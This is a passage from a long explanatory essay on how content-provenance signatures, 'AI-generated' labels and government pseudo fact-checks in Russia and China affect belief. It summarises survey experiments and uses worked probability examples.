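Mistaken doubt also seems to hurt the publisher. People who thought the image was AI-made rated the outlet's accuracy, trustworthiness and quality lower, even when the photograph was real, and fewer of them wanted its newsletter. It is unclear which causes which, because readers with a low opinion of an outlet may be quicker to call its pictures fake. Adena and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of belief using the random assignment of the labelled AI image, which made more people think they had seen an AI picture. This analysis again linked that belief to lower ratings,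 but the result for newsletter requests was too imprecise to be informative. The Conversation has a good reputation, so a distrusted outlet would probably face more of this doubt and have less goodwill to offset it.

### The liar's dividend

Widespread doubt about genuine pictures makes it easier for people to dismiss embarrassing evidence as fake, and the benefit they gain is known as the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read a response that the politician might have given. Calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician more than staying silent or apologising did. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

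Politicians' denials failed against video, which suggests that people at the time treated footage as proof in itself. Footage should become weaker evidence as generated video becomes more convincing, and a label would then have to supply some of the proof that footage used to provide alone. Feng, Trattner and Adena did not test a label against a politician's denial, but Bayes' rule shows what the label's effect would depend on.

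Suppose a politician denies 90 per cent of the fake clips that could damage him and 60 per cent of the genuine ones. If a reader was 50 per cent sure a clip was genuine, his denial should lower her confidence to 40 per cent. The table shows what her confidence would be if a newspaper then labelled the clip. It uses the labelling rates from the earlier examples, but the politician's own party replaces the government that certifies footage against its interest.

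| What the reader thinks of the newspaper | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the clip after the denial and the label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 | 96% |
| As likely as not to be run by his opponents | 2 | 57% |
| Certainly run by his opponents | 1 | 40% |
| Certainly run by his own party | 20 | 93% |

A politician who dismisses a real clip as fake most needs to persuade his own supporters, who are also the people most likely to think that a critical newspaper would certify a fake. That newspaper's label therefore increases belief in the clip mainly among people who would have doubted him anyway. A label from a friendly newspaper would persuade his supporters, but friendly newspapers seldom publish such clips.

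Labels could even increase the liar's dividend for material that lacks them. Suppose that no fake carries a valid record and that a reader starts out 50 per cent confident that a clip is genuine. If one in ten genuine clips carries a record, a missing one should lower that confidence only to 47 per cent. If nine in ten do, confidence should fall to 9 per cent. It would then be easier to accuse a bystander who films police violence on an old phone of forgery, or an official who leaks a recording and needs to stay anonymous, and these are often the people whose evidence a government most wants to discredit.

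Feng and his co-authors also warn that malicious actors may introduce gaps in provenance records to make genuine media look less credible. This could work well, since in their experiment an invalid record lowered a genuine news article's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale. The original file would still pass the check, but viewers who saw only the damaged copy would have no reason to look for the original.

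### Signing the news in wartime

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, chose to sign its own material despite these uncertainties. CEETV's *Suspilne launches beta version of C2PA content authenticity verification technology* (2026) reports that the broadcaster introduced the system on its website in July 2026 and presented it as a step towards strengthening audience trust. According to Suspilne, readers who open the "cr" mark on an image can see who published it and what changes the publisher made. The BBC's research department and its international charity, BBC Media Action, worked with Suspilne on what CEETV's *BBC* (2026) calls a "nutrition label" for its content.

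The decision fits a wider change in what broadcasters expect from the standard. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (Kodera, 2026) is a Japanese article on AI disinformation in Ukraine and a provenance conference in Tokyo. It argues that people once hoped signatures would help expose fakes, but that the task now is to work out how to sign what is genuine, because generated video has become hard to tell from real footage.

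For a broadcaster at war, the most obvious use of a signature is to counter impersonation. If someone circulates a forged bulletin with Suspilne's logo, a viewer who trusts Suspilne can look for the signed original on its site. This helps only if she checks, because a forged clip on a social network will not carry a notice that its signature is missing. A viewer who thinks Suspilne serves the government would learn from a signature only that Suspilne published the clip.

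Technical gaps could also bring back the problem Feng found with incomplete records. Kodera notes that Adobe's Premiere supports the standard but specialised news editing programs do not, so a broadcaster often can't keep an unbroken record from camera to screen. The broadcaster can avoid showing viewers a broken history by signing only the finished item, as the BBC does with footage from the public. That makes the record easier to understand, but then only the broadcaster vouches for everything that happened before publication.

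## What do "AI-generated" labels do to belief, and does the labeller matter?

Signed photographs are still rare, but the law now requires AI labels in much of the world. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must put machine-readable marks in their output, though generators already on the market had until the start of December to comply. Anyone who uses such a tool professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it visibly. The Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, so much of what ordinary users post falls outside it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so, but doesn't strictly require them. China's rules, in force since September 2025, cover AI-made text, audio, images and video. Pawelczyk,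 Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, note that these rules also penalise anyone who removes a label or puts one on human work. In February 2026, India amended its rules to require online platforms to label synthetic media, and the largest platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic.

Platforms apply these labels unevenly. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They uploaded 59 pictures and videos from ten AI tools, most with standard provenance signals intact. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61 per cent). The researchers also examined 400 posts found with search words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". Forty-three were deepfakes, of which only 14 (33 per cent) carried a platform's AI label. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The counts are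 small, and the researchers identified deepfakes by eye, so they probably missed the most convincing ones.

At that rate, a missing label is weak evidence that a clip is genuine. Suppose a viewer thinks a clip has a 20 per cent chance of being a deepfake, and platforms label a third of deepfakes and no genuine clips. Seeing no label should lower her estimate only to 14 per cent.

### Pictures and arguments

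An AI label indicates where content came from, but people also use it to judge whether the content is true. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested this in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), with two experiments on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw no label, and the rest saw one of several labels. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

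| Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| "AI-generated" (first experiment) | −0.14 |
| "False" (first experiment) | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" (first experiment) | −0.27 |
| Misleading and AI-generated (second experiment) | −0.34 |

Every label lowered belief, including the one that mentioned only how the image was made. But the "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people wanted to share, like or comment on the post. Some people may just want to share a joke, as with false headlines.

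Since every image in these experiments was misleading, participants who took "AI-generated" to mean "false" were always right. That inference is riskier when some labelled content is accurate. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. The line lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but didn't change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. Wang and colleagues drew their sample at random from British addresses, whereas many online experiments rely on volunteers, so the small effect is probably a fair guide to the country in mid-2024.

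The penalty may also fade as people learn about generative AI. Half of Wang's participants first read a short description of the technology and its use in journalism. The published estimates imply a penalty of roughly 0.08 points in that group and 0.24 in the other. Only about half of the people asked had heard much about generative AI at the time.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were randomly told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Of the people told that AI was the author, 94.6 per cent believed it, but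 their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about two points either way. The labels also didn't change how accurate people judged the argument to be or how willing they were to share it.

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider what evidence the content provides. A photograph of a burning building is evidence of a fire only because a camera must have been there, so it loses that value if AI made it. An argument for importing cheaper medicines is about as good or bad whoever wrote it, so learning who did takes little away from it. An AI label can therefore help somewhat against fabricated footage, but hardly at all against large volumes of AI-written propaganda.

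Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, to maximise the chance of detecting any effect of the label. But they called the model an "expert", and a label saying "written by a chatbot" might reduce persuasion more. Older participants responded less favourably to a message credited to AI than to the same message credited to a human expert.

### Posts without a label

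Putting warnings on some false stories can raise belief in false stories without warnings, and AI labels might have the same side effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for this effect in April 2025 among 877 Instagram users in Germany. Everyone saw twelve posts, six with AI-made or AI-altered images and six with genuine news photographs, and said whether the event shown had happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

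The labels lowered belief in the images they appeared on by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two wordings worked equally well. Belief in images without a label rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much, which is a small implied authenticity effect. Most of the rise seems to have been in belief in genuine photographs, which gained 0.024, while unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, too little to distinguish from chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to settle which images the effect applies to. If it applies mainly to genuine photographs, it is partly a benefit, since many people wrongly suspect them.

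The figures allow a rough estimate of how patchy labelling can be before it does more harm than good. Let *s* be the share of AI fakes that a platform labels. Taking the larger estimate for the side effect, average belief in AI fakes changes by

−0.091 × *s* + 0.019 × (1 − *s*).

This is negative whenever *s* is above about 17 per cent. At the 33 per cent that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, average belief falls by 0.017, about a fifth of what complete labelling would achieve. The calculation assumes that the side effect is the same at every level of coverage, although it might shrink as people see fewer labels. It also leaves out false posts made without AI.

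AI labels may do the most damage on those posts. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU a mix of true and false posts, some with AI-made images and some with real photographs. The false posts with real photographs included old or cropped pictures with misleading captions. Participants said whether they believed each post's claim.

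| Post | Effect of using AI labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More people rejected it (84.9 per cent, against 82.1 without labels) |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim, real photograph | More people believed it |
| True claim, real photograph | No clear change |

Labels helped 28 more people in every thousand reject a false claim with an AI image. But across all four kinds of post, people in the labelled feeds were slightly worse at telling true claims from false than people who saw no labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that some people mistake an AI label for a misinformation warning, or that looking out for AI makes them forget older kinds of deception.

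The overall loss depends partly on the experiment's equal mix of the four kinds. Few real feeds contain as many true claims with AI pictures as false ones. But if miscaptioned photographs are more common than AI fakes, the harm could be larger than the experiment suggests. The figures also combine people who saw only correct labels with people who saw some incorrect ones, and the mistakes probably weakened the benefit.

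Implied authenticity should depend on trust in the labeller. A missing label reassures only people who think the platform looked for AI and would have labelled it. A viewer who suspects the platform of leaving its allies' AI content unlabelled has no reason to be reassured, so distrust may protect her from this side effect. Neither experiment tested this. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no differences between the groups they compared, but only 27 of their 877 participants placed themselves on the political right, where the American research finds the strongest distrust of fact-checkers.

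### A reversal in China

In 2023 Ziv Epstein and three co-authors tested wordings for AI labels in five countries, including Mexico and Brazil. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) report in *Labeling Synthetic Content* that people most consistently connected "AI-generated" with content that AI had made, but that "Manipulated" and "Not real" were better labels for misleading content. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, "AI-generated" also had fairly neutral associations in the US, Mexico and Brazil. A regulator who wants to inform people about origin without casting doubt on the content therefore has reason to choose that phrase, and much the same wording can be used in several countries.

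People can understand a phrase the same way and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, ran an experiment in China in spring 2024, before the labelling rules took effect. They had GPT-4 write eight health posts in the style of the social network Weibo. Four gave correct advice and four repeated rumours that a national fact-checking site had debunked. The 433 participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red line at the top stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

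Without labels, participants rated the correct posts about 0.8 points more credible than the false ones. The label lowered the credibility of the correct posts by 0.21 points and, according to Lin and Zhang's fitted model, raised that of the false posts by about 0.71. The labels were meant to make people more careful, but participants who saw them rated correct and false posts about equally credible.

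The label reduced the credibility of correct posts more among participants with more negative views of AI. On food safety, one of the two topics, negative views also weakened the label's boost to false posts, but even these participants found false posts more credible when they were labelled.

Lin and Zhang think readers see machines as objective, which helps claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which counts against careful explanation. They connect this to public optimism about technology in China, but they had no comparison group in another country, and other explanations also fit. Readers might take the words "was detected" to mean that someone had checked the post and found nothing wrong except its authorship. Or the red line may have made readers less sure of their own judgement, which would pull high and low ratings towards the middle.

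One experiment with eight texts and a mostly young, university-educated sample is weak evidence, and in the American and European experiments labels made false posts less credible. But those experiments mostly used pictures, whose value as evidence depends on their origin. Health advice is text, and readers who can't check it may well trust a machine more than a stranger. If the result is replicated, compulsory labels could make false medical claims more credible wherever people think well of AI.

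### Changing the name of the labeller

Most of these labels didn't identify the labeller, so readers could hardly act on any distrust of it. Lin and Zhang's participants didn't learn who had detected the AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told theirs that "the platform" ran a labelling system, without naming the platform. Wang and colleagues named a company's product, ChatGPT, but as the writer of the article rather than the labeller.

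Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) compared labels from different sources in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*. In April 2025 they showed 1,018 people, representative of the Dutch population, an AI-made picture with a false caption about climate change or immigration. One picture showed the Frisian Islands under water, and another showed refugees camping in a public park. Some participants saw no label. The others saw a notice stating that the photo was AI-made and the post's claim misleading. Only the notice's source varied: an AI system, independent fact-checkers or other users (a community note).

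| Source of the notice | Credibility of the picture (1–7) | Agreement with the false claim (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI system | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-checkers | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Other users | 3.33 | 2.69 |

The labels probably reduced credibility slightly, although the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant and Weikmann and colleagues conclude that the labels were ineffective overall. Credibility was 0.29 points lower in the three labelled groups combined than in the unlabelled group, which by a rough calculation is more than twice the difference chance alone would typically produce. The experiment was too small to rank the labels.

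Trust in the source made surprisingly little difference. Participants rated how fair and trustworthy fact-checkers were before the experiment, and the fact-checkers' notice worked about equally well whatever they answered. Martel and Rand, with more than 14,000 participants, found that warnings lowered belief about half as much among Americans who distrusted fact-checkers. A difference of that size could easily go undetected among the roughly 250 Dutch people who saw each notice, especially when the notice had such a small effect.

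In the posts about immigration, the community note lowered agreement with the false claim from 3.31 to 2.56, the only difference between a label and no label that was clearly larger than chance. The note also lowered the picture's credibility most among people with little trust in fact-checkers and among those most hostile to immigration, who were otherwise the most inclined to believe the pictures. This fits the idea that people who reject experts will listen to other users. But Weikmann and colleagues tested many combinations, and some would look significant by chance. Participants also recalled the note's source less accurately than that of the fact-checkers' label, which weakens any explanation that depends on who wrote the note.

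Gamage and colleagues found that a label's design also affects how much people trust it. They showed 911 people social media content with one of ten label designs or none. The designs differed in tone, colour, icon, position and amount of detail. Labels made people more likely to think that AI had made or edited the content, but didn't significantly change engagement with the posts. A platform or government can therefore make people trust its labels more by redesigning them, without becoming any more reliable.

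Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked about labellers in five online discussion groups with 18 people in all. Half of the participants worried about the power that labelling would give to a platform or an authority, and some suspected companies of pushing an agenda. They couldn't agree on a better labeller, and their suggestions included the government, the platforms, user communities, AI companies and the uploaders themselves. Yet in the researchers' survey, about three-quarters of participants who had just used labels said they would like them on real platforms.

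### When the labels are wrong

Labellers sometimes miss AI images and sometimes put AI labels on real photographs. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures. The new wording offends fewer photographers but gives viewers less information.

In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, one group saw a feed in which a third of the posts were wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled. Four in six AI images carried a label, as did two in six real photographs, so a label had a likelihood ratio of only 2. A viewer who thought an image equally likely to be real or AI-made should have put the chance that it was AI-made at 67 per cent after seeing a label, whereas a perfect label would have justified certainty.

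The participants didn't know this and kept relying on the labels. They were more inclined than the group that saw correct labels to believe posts with AI images, whether the claims were true or false, presumably because some of the AI images had no label. Their judgements of posts with real photographs hardly changed.

When asked directly, people sounded far less forgiving. Most survey participants thought users would lose trust in a labelling system if they became aware of even occasional mistakes. One discussion group member said, "To me, if it even happens once then no trust." Answers to a hypothetical question probably exaggerate, but people also behaved more forgivingly than they talked because they can punish only the mistakes they notice, and most viewers can't tell when a label is wrong. A photographer whose own picture gets an AI label notices at once, and so does a witness who filmed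 the event in question. An honest labeller's mistakes will therefore tend to be exposed by the people with the strongest grievance. If the public distrusts the labeller, it can expect them to see each mistake as deliberate.

A labeller could try to prevent this by admitting in advance that it makes mistakes. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a social media feed built on this principle. Uploaders explain how and why they used AI, an automatic detector checks the image, and the design calls for showing viewers the detector's measured accuracy and known weaknesses. Fifteen viewers used the feed to examine posts about the conflict between the US and Iran. They found the uploaders' explanations useful for judging trustworthiness, but approving of an explanation did not always make them trust the image. They also questioned the detector's reliability. The test was too small to show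 whether admitting errors makes people rely on labels more sensibly or just less. Relying on them less would still be an improvement where a third of the labels are wrong.

### Distrust of AI and distrust of the labeller

A person who distrusts AI and a person who distrusts the labeller may both be called sceptics, but an AI label affects them differently. The first is ready to dismiss a picture once she believes that AI made it. The second doubts that AI made it at all. Separating the two steps makes this clearer:

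belief in the event = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Here *p* is the viewer's estimate of the chance that AI made the picture. She puts the chance that the event happened at *a* if AI made the picture and at *c* if a camera took it. The label changes only *p*, and her trust in the labeller determines by how much. Her opinion of AI determines *a*, and so how much a change in *p* affects her belief that the event happened.

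Suppose a viewer starts with *p* at 40 per cent and *c* at 80 per cent. An honest labeller puts AI labels on 80 per cent of AI pictures and 2 per cent of real ones, while a captured labeller puts them on 80 per cent of both.

| The viewer's opinion of AI pictures | Belief before the label | After a label from a labeller she trusts | After a label from one she thinks as likely as not to be captured |
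|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely show real events (*a* = 10%) | 52% | 13% | 40% |
| Often illustrate real events (*a* = 50%) | 68% | 51% | 63% |

Distrust of AI increases the label's effect on belief, and distrust of the labeller reduces it. The label lowers belief by 12 points for a viewer who distrusts both and by 17 points for one who distrusts neither. An experimenter could not tell from the similar size of these drops how different their causes were. Experimenters need to ask viewers separately whether AI made the picture and whether the event happened, and to vary the labeller's name.

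Distrust of AI can apply to both a label and the content it labels. When an AI system issued the notice in Weikmann's experiment, participants who thought AI unfair and inaccurate had reason to reject both the notice and the picture. These reasons could cancel out, which may be why participants' trust in AI made no difference to how well that notice worked.

An AI label sometimes raises belief. Lin and Zhang's participants behaved as though AI authorship counted in favour of a rumour, so *a* was larger than *c*. In that case, distrust of the labeller would protect people, because they would not take its claim about AI seriously. A label can also raise belief if the viewer thinks the labeller is hostile. If she is sure that a platform puts AI labels mostly on real footage of police violence, a label lowers her estimate that AI made the clip and in effect authenticates it for her.

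Platforms could reduce distrust of the labeller somewhat by showing who applied each label. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that uploaders had applied about 40 per cent of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. An uploader who admits to using AI usually gains nothing by it, so even a viewer who distrusts the platform has good reason to believe the admission. Instagram and TikTok show viewers whether the uploader or the platform applied a label, but X and YouTube don't.

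However, LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. An honest newsroom in a low-trust country would therefore lose trust every time it labelled an AI illustration, while a propagandist who removed the marks would lose none unless he was caught.

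## What happens when a distrusted government issues the verdict?

Governments label content too, and they often have an obvious interest in the result. A ministry that declares a damaging report fake may be right or may be lying, and citizens who distrust it can rarely find out which. Some governments exploit this uncertainty through pseudo fact-checking, which uses the fact-check format to discredit criticism. The government, or a channel that works for it, marks an embarrassing report "fake" and adds the pictures, links and confident tone of an independent fact-check. Russia also labels whole outlets and individuals "foreign agents", whereas a pseudo fact-check targets a single story.

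### How the format spread

Martin Innes of Cardiff University says in Diálogo Américas' *How Kremlin Uses False Fact Checks to Spread Disinformation* that authoritarian states have always borrowed fact-checking methods for propaganda, and that Russia made the practice more organised after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Zavadskaya and Alyukov, in *It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth*, date the modern Russian version to 2017, when the state broadcaster RT opened a "Factcheck" section on its website. During the pandemic, the Russian government launched several sites and social media channels that dismissed criticism of its response as fake. The invasion brought television programmes such as *Anti-Fake* and a multilingual network of websites and Telegram channels called War on Fakes. Governments in Cambodia, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and China have also adopted the format,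 and researchers have described it in Brazil and India.

In January 2023 a Russian missile hit an apartment building in Dnipro, Ukraine, and killed dozens of people. Pro-Russian propagandists responded with a slick fake fact-check that shifted the blame away from Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Fake 'Fact-Checks' Seek to Obscure Russian Role in War* (2023).

Fake fact-checking is useful to the Kremlin partly because it hides the certifier. DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022) explains that conspiracy theories about Russia's enemies often used to come from officials and pundits who were easily recognised as biased. A channel that looks like an independent fact-checker can make the same claims without that handicap. For example, a reader might think there is an 80 per cent chance that a ministry would call any embarrassing story fake,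 but only a 20 per cent chance that an unfamiliar channel with a professional layout would.

Russia has since tried to build an international certifier. World Youth Festival's *Dialogue on Fakes 2.0 Forum Presented Concept of International Fact-Checking Association* reports, from the organisers' side, that the state news agency TASS and ANO Dialogue Regions signed a memorandum in November 2024 to found the Global Fact-Checking Network. *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking*, from the European disinformation observatory EDMO, describes the main backers as Kremlin-controlled outlets that have run disinformation campaigns in several countries. Zavadskaya and Alyukov also link ANO Dialog to War on Fakes. Euronews (2025) notes that the new network's name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, an established association of fact-checkers, and doubts that this is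 a coincidence.

According to the German broadcaster DW, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, accused Western fact-checkers of "biased pseudo-fact-checking" when she presented the network. Both sides now make this accusation, so readers can't use it to decide between them. The checks themselves offer better evidence. Maiquel Rosauro, who analysed the network's output for the fact-checking agency Lupa, found one check that rebutted a claim the targeted newspaper had never made. In another, the network accused the Norwegian broadcaster NRK of lying about Russian influence on ChatGPT, but didn't mention the investigation on which NRK had based its report. Few readers would open the original articles and notice these problems.

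Google blocked the fact-checking network's account in November 2026, and the Russian embassy in Washington called this arbitrary censorship. The network has more than 130 experts from 55 countries, according to Kazakov (2026) in *Посольство РФ осудило блокировку Google-аккаунта ассоциации по фактчекингу*, an article on a Russian state news site. People who already distrust American platforms may take the block as a sign that the network is saying something true.

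### An experiment in wartime Russia

Zavadskaya and Alyukov tested how pseudo fact-checks affect people who live under the government behind them. Between 26 September and 2 October 2023, 2,949 people in Russia read a news post from an invented Telegram channel called "Our Town". The researchers randomly varied three things, in what statisticians call a 2 × 2 × 2 factorial design:

- The post was about a missile attack in Ukraine or about inflation in Russia.
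- It favoured the regime or its critics. One version of the missile story blamed the Russian government for the destruction, for example, and the other blamed Ukrainian air defence.
- Some participants read only the news post, while others also read a second post that debunked it from the opposite side.

The pro-regime debunking posts copied the style of War on Fakes, and the anti-regime posts copied the style of Provereno.Media, an independent Russian fact-checker. More than 80 per cent of each group correctly answered a factual question about what they had read. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to present a chance result as a prediction.

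| Outcome | Effect of adding a debunking post |
|---|---|
| Credibility of the news post (1 to 4) | −0.25 on average |
| Trust in traditional and in online media | No clear change |
| Blame for Russia, Ukraine or the West | No clear change |
| Agreement that the war is too complicated to assign blame (−2 to +2), all participants | +0.15 |
| The same, critics of President Putin | +0.36 |
| The same, critics of the ruling party | +0.43 |
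| The same, supporters of no party in parliament | +0.33 |
| The same, people who distrust television | +0.27 |

All four debunking posts, whether pro-regime or anti-regime, lowered the news post's credibility, by 0.16 to 0.47 points. Zavadskaya and Alyukov suspect that the most effective one, a pro-regime post about the missile attack, appealed to national pride by presenting the accusation as an insult to Russia. People also rated posts from their own side as more credible, by 0.3 to 0.6 points in most comparisons. Critics of Putin discounted pro-regime posts more heavily than his supporters discounted anti-regime ones.

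Media trust may have stayed the same simply because one post can't shift an attitude that people have formed over years. In a separate Russian survey, general statements about the danger of disinformation did lower trust in the media. A government that wants people to distrust all news may therefore do better by constantly talking about fakes than by debunking individual claims.

The debunking posts came from channels invented for the experiment and named no ministry, though critics may have guessed the regime's involvement from the style or the argument. The experiment is therefore a fair test of a disguised pseudo fact-check but a weaker test of an official verdict. Because every debunking post also contradicted the story, the fact-check styling may have added little beyond the contradiction. The debunking posts also displayed slightly more likes than the news posts, which could have helped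 them.

Zavadskaya and Alyukov cite research in which Russians answered pollsters honestly about Putin but overstated their support for the invasion. Supporters may also feel safer taking part in surveys, while some critics may be more eager than usual to be heard. Random assignment keeps these tendencies from biasing the comparison between groups, because people who misstate their views should be about equally common in each.

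That protection would fail if a debunking post made critics more cautious, since answering "it's too complicated" lets them avoid a risky question. Zavadskaya and Alyukov looked for signs of this. If respondents were answering out of fear, posts hostile to the regime should have produced more evasion than friendly ones, and more declarations of support for the ruling party. They found neither. The sample was better educated and more urban than the country as a whole, and 62 per cent of it supported Putin.

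### Doubt can be enough

Only the regime's critics became more likely to say that the war was too complicated to assign blame. If simple confusion were the cause, it should have affected the undecided at least as much, so Zavadskaya and Alyukov tentatively prefer another explanation. Blaming the government is risky in Russia and can feel like betraying one's country, so two contradictory stories give critics an excuse not to judge. Lisa Wedeen observed something similar in wartime Syria, where the many claims and counterclaims gave the regime's critics an excuse for doing nothing.

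A pseudo fact-check can therefore succeed without persuading anyone that the report is false. Suppose a viewer is 85 per cent sure that a Russian missile destroyed the building, and will blame the government only if she is at least 80 per cent sure. A channel then labels the story "fake". An honest channel would apply this label to 80 per cent of false stories and 2 per cent of true ones, and a captured channel to 80 per cent of each.

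| Her estimate of the chance that the channel is captured | How sure she is of the story after the verdict |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 100% | 85% |

If she puts the chance of capture at 50 per cent, she still believes the story but is no longer sure enough to blame anyone. At 80 per cent the verdict barely affects her, but if fear raises the certainty she needs to 83 per cent, even this small effect keeps her quiet. Disguising the source also matters a great deal. If the verdict appears to come from a channel she gives a 20 per cent chance of capture, rather than a ministry she gives 80, she ends up 55 per cent sure of the story instead of 82. A distrusted government only needs to create doubt, which gives it an advantage over an honest publisher, who needs people to believe something.

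The Russian results fit this account only loosely. Supporters' credibility ratings shifted more often than critics' did, as expected if critics discount the regime's verdicts, but supporters were also the larger group, so their shifts were easier to detect. Debunking also had no clear effect on how much people blamed Russia. Participants rated each country's blame separately from the statement about complexity, so a critic could agree that the war was complicated and still blame Russia as much as before.

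The figures for critics also combine debunking posts from both sides, so a well-founded refutation of a Kremlin claim may give critics the same excuse as a pseudo fact-check. Zavadskaya and Alyukov recommend that independent outlets confirm true stories where they can, as an authenticity label is meant to do, instead of always refuting false ones.

*Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024) reports simultaneous experiments in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine in late 2022. Independent fact-checks lowered belief in false pro-Kremlin claims, mainly in Russia and Ukraine, but didn't change which side people supported.

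### When a denied rumour turns out to be true

The Chinese government has long denied rumours, and some of its denials have been publicly discredited. In 2012 Wang Lijun, a vice-mayor, went to a US consulate, and state security officers later took him away. His city government announced that he was receiving "vacation-style treatment" for his health, and the phrase became a joke across the Chinese internet. In late 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a disease like SARS, and the authorities reprimanded him for spreading rumours. He died of COVID-19 a few weeks later, and the government then declared him a martyr.

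Wang and Huang (2021), in *When "Fake News" Becomes Real*, used a survey experiment in China to test how people respond when a government denies a rumour that turns out to be true. According to Big Think's *Study*, one group read a rumour about the government's car registration policy, another read the government's denial, and a third learned that the denied rumour had proved true. People who read the denial believed the rumour less. Those who learned the rumour was true believed the denial less and were slightly less satisfied with how the government handled car registration.

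Three weeks later the researchers showed a new rumour and a new denial to members of the third group and to people who had not taken part before. Those who had seen the first denial discredited were much less likely to believe the new one and were less satisfied with the government. People who return for a second survey may differ from newcomers, so this comparison is less reliable than the first. Still, the effect appears to have lasted for weeks, whereas most effects of a single message fade within days.

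This finding is the closest of those on government verdicts to a direct test of the captured-certifier model, in which people should discount a certifier's later labels once they learn that it has lied. For example, if a reader puts the chance of capture at 20 per cent and the chance that a rumour is true at 50 per cent, a denial should lower her belief in the rumour to 18 per cent. If she then learns that the rumour was true, her estimate of the chance of capture should rise to 91 per cent, and a denial of another equally plausible rumour should lower her belief in it only from 50 to 48 per cent.

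Readers who think an office denied a plan honestly and then changed its mind would forgive more than the model predicts. A government that controls the press can also keep most false denials from coming to light, but Wang and Huang think this makes the rare exposure more memorable.

Governments don't always lose much support when their claims are corrected. In *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, Xiang and Neo tested outside corrections of favourable government claims on 2,186 people in China in June 2021. Some participants read only neutral background on the economy or air pollution. Others also read an official claim, either that the economy had grown by 6.7 per cent in 2016 or that Beijing's air had become cleaner in 2014. A third group read the background, the claim and then a correction that drew on sources such as university economists or Peking University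 researchers, whose pollution estimate was about 15 per cent above the official one.

| Points above the group that read only the background, out of 100 | After the official claim | After the claim and its correction |
|---|---|---|
| View of the economy | +8.7 | +5.4 |
| Support for the government (economy) | +6.6 | +4.1 |
| View of air quality | +9.0 | +5.0 |
| Support for the government (air) | +9.6 | +7.0 |

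The corrections lowered people's confidence in official figures by about four points, so their opinion of the certifier fell mildly. Support remained higher than among people who had heard nothing. This need not contradict Wang and Huang, who tested what happens when events prove the government wrong. Xiang and Neo's participants had to weigh a ministry's word against that of academics. Among participants who did not belong to the Communist Party, support after the correction of the economic claim was no longer clearly higher than among those who had read only the background. Support was still higher after the correction of the air claim.

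### What makes a Chinese rebuttal believable

Chinese authorities publish rumour rebuttals in large numbers. *In Punishment We Trust* (Chen and Lu, 2024) examined 2,938 of them, all about COVID-19, from a rumour-debunking account on Weibo. Government accounts wrote 61 per cent and media accounts 21 per cent. Fifty-five per cent offered no evidence, and about a fifth reported a punishment. In one case, police detained a man in Sichuan for four days because he had falsely claimed that three customers at a hotpot restaurant had caught the virus.

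Chen and Lu then asked 493 Chinese internet users to rate invented rebuttals of a rumour about new infections in the city of Lanzhou. Each person read eight posts in which six features varied at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately.

| Feature of the rebuttal | Change in credibility (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Reports a punishment for spreading the rumour | +0.54 |
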